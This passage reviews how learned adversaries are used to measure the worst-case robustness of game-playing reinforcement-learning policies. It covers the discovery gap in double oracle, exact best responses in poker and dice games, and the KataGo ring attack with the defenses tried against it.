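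### When the retrained policy holds up

Fresh adversaries don't always win, but they did in a 2020 study. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues trained simulated robots to drive to a goal, then trained adversaries to steer them to a different one by altering their motor commands. Under attack, the robots reached the adversary's goal about 11 times per episode and their own about once.

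Lee and colleagues tried three defenses. Training a robot from scratch failed, whether the adversary was learning alongside it or was already trained. Fine-tuning a trained robot against a trained adversary worked better. For five previously vulnerable robots, average visits per episode to the adversary's goal fell to 6, and visits to the robot's own goal rose to nearly 6.

These averages combine three robots that had learned to resist the original adversary with two that had not. When Lee and colleagues trained new adversaries, they struggled against the three resistant robots and succeeded against the other two. Testing with the original adversary and testing with new ones therefore led to the same conclusion about every robot, whereas the two tests led to opposite conclusions about Gleave and colleagues' runners.

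These adversaries' limited power may be part of the reason. They changed the robot's commands but not its observations, so a good policy could detect that it was off course and correct at the next step. The resistant robots also issued commands at the extremes of the permitted range, −1 or +1, much more often than before fine-tuning. Among 20 other policies for a car-like robot, those that used extreme commands more often were also harder to attack.

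Vinitsky and colleagues describe a loophole that could produce this pattern. If the simulator limits the sum of the policy's and the adversary's commands, the policy can cancel some of the adversary's influence by keeping its own command at the limit. They closed the loophole in their experiments by limiting each command separately. If Lee and colleagues' robots were exploiting it, their resistance to the adversary would not carry over to a shove from outside.

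The fine-tuned robots also did worse when they weren't under attack, reaching their own goal 9.4 times per episode, down from 11.5. Lee and colleagues add that constant switching between extremes wears out real machinery. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only five robots and one training algorithm for all the new adversaries, so it doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

### The discovery gap

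Game theory gives an exact expression for what a test against known adversaries leaves out. It comes from work on double oracle, a method for solving games with too many strategies to list. The method keeps a short list of strategies for each player and works out how to mix them. It then searches the whole game for each player's best response to the other's mix, adds it to that player's list, and repeats.

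Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, compare two measures of the mixtures that result. The first counts only what a player could gain by switching to a strategy on the final lists, and the second counts what a player could gain from any strategy in the game. The two are related by

full exploitability = exploitability against the lists + discovery gap

Write Πᵢ for player i's final list, Sᵢ for all of that player's strategies, and uᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ) for what strategy s earns against the opponent's final mixture. The discovery gap is then the sum over both players of

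max over s in Sᵢ of uᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ) − max over s in Πᵢ of uᵢ(s, π₋ᵢ)

Everything on the list is also a strategy in the full game, so neither player's term can be negative. Wang and colleagues add the two players' gains without halving them, so their "exploitability" corresponds to NashConv.

Suppose both players' lists in rock-paper-scissors contain only rock and paper. Both players settle on paper, and neither can gain by switching to rock, so exploitability against the lists is 0. Scissors would win 1 point per game against either player, so the discovery gap is 2. A test against every strategy found so far would give both players a perfect score, even though they lose every game to scissors.

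Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, exploitability against the lists shrinks as learning goes on. Their proof doesn't cover the discovery gap. Measuring that gap requires computing a new best response to the final mixture, because the method computed the best responses already on the lists against earlier mixtures.

In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response. If the players adopt an equilibrium of the game restricted to their lists, no strategy on the lists can exploit them, so any remaining exploitability is the discovery gap. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, Wang and colleagues' method reduced it to nearly zero after about 20 best-response searches, while an older method that resets its mixture whenever the list grows needed about 55. In larger games, a newly trained adversary has to stand in for the exact best response. If it gains more than the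 best strategy on the list, the difference is a lower bound on that player's share of the gap.

### What makes an adversary fresh

Reusing an old adversary without further training takes the least compute. Lee and colleagues expected such an adversary to stop working well once the policy had changed substantially, because it had learned from the policy's earlier behavior. The old adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence that the new policy is robust.

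A warm start is a compromise in which the tester copies the old adversary's parameters and continues training against the new policy. The adversary needs less training this way because it can already control its body or play legal and sensible moves. Wang and colleagues note that earlier double-oracle research used warm starts to train best responses. Some methods for training robust policies alternate between updating the policy and updating a learned adversary, and these also carry the adversary over from one round to the next.

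The drawback is that the adversary may keep its old strategy. Two players who train together can reach a local equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change in strategy even though a very different strategy would win. A learner that starts from the old opponent and improves in small steps may never leave that equilibrium. Gleave and colleagues expected their attack to work even on policies in a local equilibrium, because an adversary with random initial parameters probably starts far enough away. Against their retrained runners, for example, a warm-started adversary would have begun with a strategy that won about 10% of games without touching the runner, while the winning strategy was to trip it. They did not train a warm-started adversary for comparison, so one might also have learned to trip the runner.

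*Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Ding, 2026), shows both the value and the limits of a random start. Ding trained policies for two-player video games with several methods, froze them, and trained new opponents, called exploiters, against each policy from three random starting points. In the Atari game Boxing, self-play sometimes produced a boxer that hid in a corner. This worked against ordinary opponents, which might never find it, but exploiters that learned to reach the corner scored heavily. The best exploiter against self-play scored about 99 points per episode.

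One of Ding's methods, Nash-DQN-Exploiter, trains each policy alongside an exploiter. A newly trained exploiter still beat the resulting boxing policy by 28 points, so the separate test was needed even though training had included an exploiter.

The exploiter's best result against a boxer trained by a related method, Nash-DQN, was a loss by 90 points. Boxing is symmetric, so an exploiter that copied the frozen policy would break even on average. The trained exploiter therefore fell at least 90 points short of the best response. Ding takes results at or below zero as evidence that a policy cannot be exploited, but we can learn almost nothing from this one about how exploitable the boxer is.

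Random and warm starts can fail for different reasons, but an adversary trained from any starting point gives a valid bound. A tester with the compute to run both can keep the adversary that leaves the policy with the lower return. In a symmetric game, a copy of the frozen policy is a useful third starting point, because it breaks even before any training, so any improvement on it exposes a weakness.

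## How close do learned adversaries come when the exact worst case is known?

Some games are small enough for a computer to find the exact best response to a frozen policy. Researchers can then train an adversary against the same policy and measure the optimisation gap directly. In small poker and dice games, learned adversaries have recovered most of the exact value. In a larger poker game, one adversary missed almost a third of the exact value, and in chess, one failed to beat policies that were far from perfect.

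### Working back through the tree

In a game with no hidden information, a computer can calculate the exact worst case by working backward from the final positions, whose scores the rules fix. When the frozen policy is to move, the computer averages the values of the possible next positions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. It averages over dice rolls in the same way, using their probabilities. When the adversary is to move, it takes the highest value. The value at the opening position is what a best response wins on average.

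Hidden cards complicate the step where the adversary moves, because it has to choose the same action in all positions that look the same to it. Such a group of positions is called an information state. To pick the action, the computer weights each position in the group by how likely the deal and the policy's earlier choices are to produce it.

Take a game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a card. The frozen policy moves first and may bet one more chip. It always bets with the king and bets half the time with the jack. The adversary holds the queen and sees a bet. A king leads to a bet twice as often as a jack does, so the policy now has the king with probability 2/3. Folding costs the adversary 1 chip. Calling wins 2 chips from a jack and loses 2 to a king, for an average of

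1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 2 = −2/3

so the best response is to call. If the computer chose separately for each position, it would call against the jack and fold against the king, for an average of 0, which only an opponent who sees the cards could achieve.

To apply the method to a neural network, Holeček and Lisý query the network at every information state and record its action probabilities. They then work backward through the game, weighting each chance outcome by its true probability. They treat simultaneous moves as sequential, with the first player's move hidden from the second. The result is exact for the recorded probabilities.

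The exact worst case is hard to compute in large games. Johanson and colleagues computed it in 2011 for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10¹⁴ decision points. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, even more than no-limit hold'em, and a computer that had examined 10¹⁸ positions per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

### A learned adversary that plans ahead

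Timbers and colleagues designed their adversary for games of this size. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead by simulating many continuations. Before each move it does the following:

1. It works out how likely the policy is to hold each possible hand, given the visible cards and the policy's actions so far.
2. It draws one hand from these probabilities and plays the game forward in simulation. On its own turns it favors moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. On the other turns the frozen policy chooses.
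3. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates how the game will end for the adversary.
4. The adversary adds this estimate to the record of every move that led there, and starts again from step 2.
5. After a fixed number of simulations, it chooses its move according to how often it tried each one.

The network learns from the adversary's own games. For each position it outputs a predicted result v and a probability p(a) for each move a, and training lowers

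(z − v)² − Σₐ q(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where z is the game's actual result, q(a) is the share of simulations that the search gave to move a, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The network thus learns to anticipate the search, which makes the next search better.

Step 1 separates this method from the usual tree search for games with hidden information. That search does not weight the hidden hands by the opponent's behavior, and it may never reach the best response, however long it runs. In the three-card game, suppose the policy bets with a jack only one time in five. After a bet, the policy holds the king with probability 5/6, so calling loses 4/3 of a chip on average and the adversary should fold. An adversary that treated the jack and the king as equally likely would value calling at 0 and wrongly call.

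The adversary never sees the policy's hand, but it needs the policy's action probabilities. If the policy is slow to run, or returns only a move, the tester can substitute an approximate model of it. Timbers and colleagues point out that this weakens the adversary but leaves the bound valid. The method requires a lot of computing power. Each experiment used roughly 128 of Google's TPU processors to play games and four more to train the network.

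### Scores against known answers

In their 2020 preprint, Timbers and colleagues first checked the method on games where the exact worst case is known. One was Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck, one private card per player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. With neural networks, the adversary recovered about 86% to 93% of the exact value in Leduc poker and 94% to 97% in Liar's Dice.

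The version published in 2022 adds a test in twelve games against players that move at random. Timbers and colleagues report that the learned adversaries won 95% to 100% of the achievable value in eleven games and 90% in limit hold'em. Nobody can calculate the exact value in Go or full-size Scotland Yard, a pursuit game, so the researchers assumed a best response would win every time.

In limit hold'em, the learned adversary can also be compared with local best response, a hand-designed opponent that Lisý and Bowling used against poker programs. Local best response also tracks how likely each hidden hand is, but it looks only a short way ahead and then values the position as if both players would check or call until the end of the hand. The figures below are NashConv, the sum of the winnings from the two seats, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

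| Frozen policy | Exact value | Local best response | Learned adversary, 2022 | Learned adversary, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) | – |
| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,310 (99%) | 2,270 (97%) | 69% |
| Plays at random | 8,800 | 5,690 (65%) | 7,960 (90%) | 99% |

In the 2020 figures, local best response does well against the always-calling policy because it assumes that its opponent will call to the end. A random player also folds and raises, so against it the assumption is wrong and the method misses a third of the available winnings. The learned adversary makes no such assumption and has to learn from experience what each action is worth. It does this almost perfectly against the random player but poorly against the always-calling policy.

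In the later version, the learned adversary's share of the exact worst-case loss rose from 69% to 97% against the simple "always call" policy and fell from 99% to 90% against the random player. (The preprint by Timbers and colleagues calls the game limit hold'em in one place and no-limit in another, but its percentages for local best response match the published ones for limit hold'em.) Without the exact value, a reader of the 2020 result could not have known that the adversary had missed nearly a third of the possible loss against the "always call" policy.

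Local best response gives no steadier results. In no-limit poker, the tester has to choose which bet sizes the method may consider. Timbers and colleagues cite two cases in which that choice alone changed the result for a fixed policy. In one, the result ranged from 496 to 3,763 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the other, it ranged from −867 to 46, so with some choices of bet sizes the supposed worst-case opponent lost heavily.

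The most an adversary can win is about 50 big blinds per hand against either of two no-limit poker policies. Against the policy that calls or raises with equal probability, the learned adversary won 47.9, and the best published result for local best response was 24.4. Against the policy that always calls, the learned adversary won 49.7 and local best response won 49.0.

Percentages make results comparable between policies that can lose very different amounts. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), on poker agents that learn to exploit weak play, uses the same measure, dividing an agent's winnings by the exact best-response value. The paper gives the ratio's range as 0 to 1, but an agent that loses money scores below 0.

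A high percentage can also hide a large shortfall. The 3% that the learned adversary missed against the caller is 60 thousandths of a big blind, and the 10% it missed against the random player is 840. If the shortfall of 60 also occurred against a strong program whose true NashConv was 50, the adversary would lose 10 and the program would appear to have no weakness. All three policies in the table also ignore their own cards, and Timbers and colleagues acknowledge the limits of such opponents. A serious poker program is harder to predict and less exploitable, so an adversary that finds most of the weakness in these policies could still find none in the program.

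### Chess and Go

The chess experiment in the 2020 preprint shows how completely a learned adversary can fail. Timbers and colleagues trained their adversary against agents at different stages of training. It beat an agent trained for 50,000 batches of data but none trained for 100,000 or more. These failures don't prove that the longer-trained agents were unbeatable. The agent's bare network, choosing moves without any search, lost to Stockfish, a standard chess program, at its weakest setting. Stockfish plays by the rules and so belongs to the adversary class, which means that a winning opponent existed at least for the bare network.

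Timbers and colleagues attribute the failure to a missing learning signal. The adversary never won a game. If every game ends in a loss, the network learns to predict a loss from every position, and the search can't tell a good move from a bad one. In poker, even a poor player wins some hands through lucky deals, and some actions earn more than others from the start of training. A method that passes every check in poker can therefore still fail in chess.

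In Go, the adversary found a way to win by exploiting how the game is scored. Play stops when both sides pass, and the rules then determine who holds which parts of the board. Such a win is legal and lowers the bound on the policy's worst-case return like any other, but it is poor evidence that the policy can be outplayed during play.

### Exact answers for games with millions of information states

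For years, most researchers reported exact exploitability in Leduc poker, which has only 936 information states. In larger games, they used learned adversaries or matches between programs. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides software that calculates exact exploitability in five games much larger than Leduc.

Four of the five games are tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex, each played under two sets of rules, with the opponent's pieces hidden. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose another under the classical rules but loses the turn under the "abrupt" rules. In the fifth game, Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The times below are for one best-response calculation on a 24-core server.

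| Game | Game states | Information states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 s |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 s |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 s |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 s |
| Abrupt dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 s |

Rudolph and colleagues report that computing the exact worst case usually takes 30 to 90 seconds across machines and games. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such research, ran out of memory on all five games on a server with 256 gigabytes. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and the new software took 0.45 seconds.

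The saving comes from a compact description called the sequence form. It lists each player's possible sequences of decisions instead of every position in the game. A policy becomes a vector with one entry per sequence, the product of the policy's own probabilities along it. With x for the adversary and y for the frozen policy, the adversary's expected winnings are

xᵀAy

where A contains the payoffs, with chance already averaged in. Since y is fixed, the computer calculates g = Ay once, and g then gives the value of each of the adversary's sequences. One backward pass over the adversary's information states picks the best action at each. The description is about 1,000 times smaller than the full game tree, and the software saves more memory by generating the entries of A as it needs them, with the work divided by the first two moves of the game.

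Computing the exact worst case here takes less compute than training a single adversary. Rudolph and colleagues compared training methods over 7,000 runs, and training a set of new adversaries for every policy would have been a very large undertaking.

Exact methods can also show that a policy has no weakness, which failed adversaries can't show, however many are trained. In classical dark Hex, Rudolph and colleagues found a strategy for the first player that wins every game. To confirm this, they calculated its expected return against an opponent that chooses all legal moves with equal probability, and got exactly 1, the maximum. Such an opponent could play any legal sequence of moves, so a strategy that always beats it will beat every opponent.

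They can also expose weaknesses that the designers did not intend. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write search programs for many games, then measured the programs' exploitability in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. One component guessed the opponent's hidden cards or dice from the opponent's actions. Adding it raised exploitability from 0.907 to 1.207 in Leduc poker and from 0.475 to 0.570 in Liar's Dice. Li and colleagues explain that a worst-case opponent can distort the guesses by acting deceptively.

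The published figures do not show how much exploitability learned adversaries missed in these games, although the new software could measure it. In 2023 Sokota and colleagues reported approximate exploitability of 0.15 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark Hex for policies trained with their method, magnetic mirror descent. Rudolph and colleagues repeated the experiment to check their own code and estimated about 0.14 and 0.20, but they give no exact values for those policies. Their main results are exact but come from other runs with other settings, so a difference from 0.15 or 0.20 could be due to either the policy or the adversary.

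*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) calculates exact exploitability in three of the five games, but again for newly trained policies. Holeček and Lisý used the exact method in phantom tic-tac-toe and learned adversaries in Battleship and 13-card Goofspiel, and they warn that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. Measuring the gap would require training adversaries against one frozen policy in one of these games and then running the exact calculation on that same policy, a step that would add about a minute.

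### From small games to large ones

Rudolph and colleagues object to small benchmark games because a program meets the same few information states repeatedly, and success depends on getting the probabilities at each one precisely right. In a large game, a program has to play well in situations that are mostly new to it. They make this argument about the policies under test, but it applies equally to a learned adversary. An adversary can try every action in every situation in Leduc poker thousands of times, but in Go it has to generalize to positions it hasn't seen. A score of 93% in Leduc poker doesn't measure how well it does that.

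Games with millions of information states are a better test of learned adversaries, though still a limited one. Four of the five are played on nine cells and end within a few moves, and an adversary that plays badly still wins some games because its opponent can't see its pieces. None of them has the difficulty that made the adversary fail in chess, where winning takes a long series of good moves and an adversary that has just started training never wins.

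A poor score in a small game is more informative than a good one. If an adversary finds only two-thirds of the exact value against a policy that always calls, it will probably do no better against a subtler policy, and the tester should fix it before using it on larger games. Timbers and colleagues found the simple poker policies particularly helpful for this while developing their method, because the exact values were already known for games of several sizes.

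In the largest games, some researchers do not measure the worst case. Fan and Farina note that best responses are hard to evaluate in these games. They tested their agents in matches against existing programs for no-limit hold'em and Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game with at least 10⁵³ information states. Over a million hands of hold'em, their agent won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the poker program Slumbot. This result measures the agent's return against only one opponent, which had never trained against it.

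## How does the result change with the adversary's training budget?

In Go, where the exact worst case is unknown, a tester can still watch how the result changes as the adversary trains for longer. Suppose the tester saves copies of the adversary during training and keeps whichever has done the most damage so far. Write C for the compute spent and ν_c for the copy saved after compute c. The best bound available at that point is

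B(C) = min over c ≤ C of J(π, ν_c)

Apart from sampling error, B(C) falls or stays level as C grows. But the curve doesn't show where the worst-case return J* lies, so a flat stretch may mean either that the adversary has reached J* or that it got stuck before reaching it. Attacks on the Go program KataGo, some of which took thousands of days of processor time, illustrate the difficulty of deciding when to stop training and how to interpret the result.

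### Search as part of the policy under test

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19×19. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, learned the game by playing against itself. Like Timbers and colleagues' adversary, it combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The positions it searches for each move are called visits.

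KataGo gets stronger with more search, measured in visits per move. With no search, the 2022 network plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo uses the same network at 512 visits and at 4,096 but chooses different moves, so these are two policies, each with its own worst-case return. A robustness result for KataGo is therefore hard to interpret without the visit count.

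### Training an adversary against a frozen KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) froze the strongest KataGo network of the time and trained an adversary against it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

Wang and colleagues gave the adversary a tree search much like the one Timbers and colleagues had used, in which KataGo's network, not the adversary's, chooses KataGo's replies. The faster version of this search treats KataGo as a player that never looks ahead. An exact version runs KataGo's full search whenever it is KataGo's turn, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. One adversary, playing against KataGo at 8 visits, won 15% of games with the faster version and 88% with the exact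 one. For the strongest adversary, the faster version worked so well that the exact one added nothing in tests of up to 128 visits. Giving this adversary more than 600 visits of its own didn't help either.

An adversary with random initial parameters loses almost every game to a strong Go program. The learned adversary in chess failed for the same reason. KataGo's training code partly addresses this problem by also training the network to predict details such as which player will own each point of the board, so the adversary can still learn something from a lost game.

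Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum, a series of opponents of increasing strength. The adversary first played a version of KataGo saved early in KataGo's training. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version. After reaching the final version, it played that version with more and more visits.

The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by inducing KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go, then passing as well, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

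They repeated the attack on the patched program with a much larger budget, 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of KataGo's training compute by their estimate. The curriculum went up to 131,072 visits. The second adversary also beat the unpatched KataGo, against which it had these results:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
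| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

The adversary loses to human amateurs. Wang and colleagues consider this important to the result, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program for longer, without revealing a particular weakness. KataGo beats players who beat the adversary, so the adversary must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

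### Three defenses

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the old adversary rarely beat the new network, winning none of 50 games at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of a small sample of 40 games at 100,000 visits.

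Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense on later versions of KataGo, along with two defenses of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself. In the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network. KataGo's ring blindness might have come from processing the board in small local patches.

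The old adversary did badly against all three. It never beat the December 2023 KataGo, the nine-round program was robust to it, and it won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. New adversaries did much better. The compute figures below come from the longer version of the study (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which has the same title and includes appendices. The "share" column gives the adversary's total training compute, including earlier training it inherited, as a share of the program's. The last column counts only the training after the adversary's starting checkpoint, the saved copy from which this round of training began.

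| Frozen program | New adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of program's compute | GPU-days since starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% | 1,697 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Continuous" | 4,096 | 65% | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | "Big" | 4,096 | 75% | 9% | 293 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | "Big" | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 293 |
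| Nine-round program | "Atari" | 512 | 81% | 5% | 1,237 |
| Nine-round program | "Stall" | 512 | 91% | 9% | 211 |
| Nine-round program | Ninth-round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% | 1,005 |
| Nine-round program | Ninth-round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | 1,005 |
| Transformer | Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | 409 |

All of these adversaries use some form of the ring attack except "gift", which induces KataGo to give up two stones for no reason. The rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from recapturing.

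The transformer's result against the old adversary was not good evidence of a defense, because that adversary had been trained against another program. Wang and colleagues had already seen the same adversary win only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two convolutional programs it hadn't trained against. Yet both programs have the ring weakness, and human players have used it to beat them.

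### One curve, several verdicts

The "atari" adversary shows how much the measured robustness depends on when training stops and how many visits the program gets in the test. Tseng and colleagues meant it as an independent check on the nine-round program, so it never played the eight intermediate versions. Atari is the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, which this adversary leaves all over the board. Its training started from an early copy of the original adversary, saved after 164 GPU-days, when it could beat the 2022 KataGo without search but had not yet learned the ring attack. All the totals below include those 164 GPU-days.

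After 500 GPU-days of training, the adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits against the program that had been through nine rounds of defense. The original adversary took longer to learn to exploit the undefended 2022 KataGo. By this comparison, the defense made the program easier to beat, although the newer run also used updated training settings.

Raising the program's search fourfold, to 1,024 visits, slightly more than quadrupled the compute the attack needed, largely because each practice game took more compute. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, the new adversary won 81% of games against the defended program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program at 4,096 visits.

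A tester who reported only the 512-visit result would conclude that less than 5% of the program's own training compute was enough to break it, while one who reported only the 4,096-visit result would conclude that nine rounds of defense had nearly solved the problem. At 1,024 visits, a tester who stopped training the adversary after 500 GPU-days would have judged the program much safer than one who continued the same run.

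The 4% also comes from a weaker test than the 81%. The adversary trained against the nine-round program at up to 512 visits, because games at higher counts took too much compute, so it never trained against the program at 4,096 visits. Its failure there could mean that the larger search removes the weakness, or that the adversary never learned to exploit the weakness against a program that looks further ahead.

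The ninth-round adversary's results help decide between these explanations. It had also trained against the final program at no more than 512 visits, yet it won 59% of games when the program used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536. If a win for the program counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the program's attacked return at 4,096 visits was 0.96 against the "atari" adversary and 0.41 against the ninth-round one. Both adversaries had the same access and used 600 visits per move, so the "atari" adversary had an optimisation gap of at least about 0.55.

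The nine-round program did even worse against an ordinary opponent. The undefended 2022 KataGo, which it had been trained from, won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. The defensive training had evidently weakened the program's general play somewhat. This opponent searched more than the adversaries did, so the results aren't fully comparable, but they suggest testing against strong existing players as well as trained adversaries.

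### Reporting a price

Since any single win rate depends so much on the budget, Tseng and colleagues propose reporting the cost of a successful attack. They define the training-compute robustness of a policy π as the smallest amount of compute that can train an adversary to beat it at a chosen rate:

T(π, p) = min { compute to train ν : ν wins at least a fraction 1 − p of games against π }

Here p is the share of games the frozen policy may still win, and the minimum is taken over every training method the tester allows. The adversary may use no more compute per move than the policy does, so that it can't win simply by searching more deeply.

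Against the nine-round program at 512 visits, reaching p = 50% takes at most 1,401 GPU-days of training, based on the "atari" adversary. At 4,096 visits, that adversary doesn't reach 50%, and the bound rises to 7,337 GPU-days, based on the ninth-round adversary and including all the training it inherited. At 65,536 visits, neither adversary reaches 50%.

Like the attacked return, the measured training compute needed to win a fraction p of games is only an upper bound, since another attack may always need less. A copy of a policy wins half its games against the original, so reaching p = 50% can't require more compute than training the policy did. If the attacker can read the weights, they can copy the policy without any training, so the required training compute is zero. The measure is therefore useful only when the attacker has limited access.

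The transformer's 467% is well above this ceiling because it includes the 2,223 GPU-days of earlier work that the adversary inherited, while the transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train. With that earlier work counted, the result doesn't seem to be evidence about robustness. But an attacker who already has the earlier adversary needs 409 more GPU-days, about 73% of the transformer's training compute.

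Percentages can also mislead because they depend on how the victim's compute is estimated and what it includes. Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14.0% of KataGo's compute, while Tseng and colleagues put it at 10% because they estimated that KataGo had used more. The nine-round program's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 21,681 for the original KataGo and 6,332 for the adversaries it trained against, but only 282 for its own defensive training. The "atari" attack used under 5% of the total, but about five times as much compute as the defensive training. A report should give both the adversary's absolute compute and what the adversary started from.

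Reporting how much compute an attack needed can show that a defense made attacks harder without stopping them. A tester who records only that each program eventually lost would miss that improvement. Wang and colleagues found that retraining their adversary against a defended KataGo took more compute for each gain in win rate than the original attack had. They thought it plausible that much more defensive training could put attacks out of reach. Reporting compute also lets readers apply the result to attackers with different resources, since an attacker with 10,000 GPU-days has a better chance against the same program than one with 100.

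The main weakness of measuring robustness by the compute needed to train an adversary is that better attack methods lower this figure even when the program hasn't changed. "Continuous" and "big" both started from the May 2023 adversary. "Continuous" trained for a further 1,098 GPU-days, with a long curriculum that kept switching to the latest KataGo version. "Big" trained for a further 293, with a simpler curriculum that raised the number of visits for a single version. Yet "big" did better even against the December 2023 program that "continuous" had trained to beat, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27% for "continuous". Tseng and colleagues suspect that "continuous" lost time on its lengthy curriculum and happened to settle on a narrow form of the ring attack that was hard to improve. An estimate based on "continuous" alone would have overstated the compute needed for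 an attack almost fourfold.

Some attacks, once discovered, can be used without training an adversary. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. The expert then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without help from a computer, and even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Discovering the attack took thousands of GPU-days, but once it was public, a strong human player could learn it with some study.

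*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes another way to save compute. Instead of training an opponent, its method, MADRID, searches for situations in which a policy plays badly. This avoids the compute-heavy tree search of the Go attacks. A legal opponent may not be able to bring these situations about, so the results don't directly bound the policy's return against one. Adversary training could still use the situations as a starting point.

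### Plateaus and different starting points

Training usually stops when the win rate levels off or the budget runs out. The "atari" adversary's win rate leveled off after 1,401 GPU-days. To test whether a different starting point would work better, Tseng and colleagues trained the "stall" adversary from the finished version of the original adversary, which could already exploit strong programs at high visit counts. They expected a stronger attack, but the new adversary learned a different form of the ring attack, in which it opens the game with several passes. After 211 more GPU-days, it won 91% of games at 512 visits. Its win rate also leveled off, and at 4,096 visits it won only 5% of games.

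Both runs stopped far short of what was possible, since the ninth-round adversary reached 59%. They had reached nearly the same result from different starts and with different attacks, which would normally look like good evidence of convergence.

Similar failures occurred in rounds five, six and eight of the nine. The adversaries did poorly against the programs they were trained to beat, so those three programs looked unusually robust. The ninth-round adversary later beat all three, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had probably become stuck refining the first attack that worked.

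A flat curve can also rise suddenly. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found the strategy that worked at high visit counts. In round seven, Tseng and colleagues planned to stop after 200 million training steps, but the win rate began to rise faster at 190 million, so they continued to 372 million. If they had planned a slightly shorter run, it would have ended just before the improvement.

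Some apparent plateaus come from the curriculum. In round four, the adversary moved from playing an intermediate version of the program to playing the final version at 64 visits, and it won only 3% of its games, with no sign of improvement. Training resumed successfully after the researchers lowered the program to 4 visits and raised the number gradually. They estimate that the failed attempt wasted 420 of the round's 1,195 GPU-days. The "gift" adversary's win rate collapsed in the same way when its curriculum jumped from 128 to 256 visits too early, then recovered after a return to 128. A budget in GPU-days measures the total compute used, and only part of that may have gone into useful training.

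Tseng and colleagues found the "gift" attack by starting from the early copy that didn't yet know the ring attack. They chose this copy to encourage exploration, and the adversary trained from it found an unrelated weakness. But an early start doesn't guarantee a new exploit, since the "atari" adversary began from the same copy and ended with a ring attack.

When an adversary was initialized from KataGo's own weights, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million steps. Other runs had shown clear progress by that point, so the researchers gave up on it. It is hard to predict which starting point will work. "Big" and "stall" both started from adversaries that had already been trained and used simple curricula, but only "big" went on to succeed at high visit counts.

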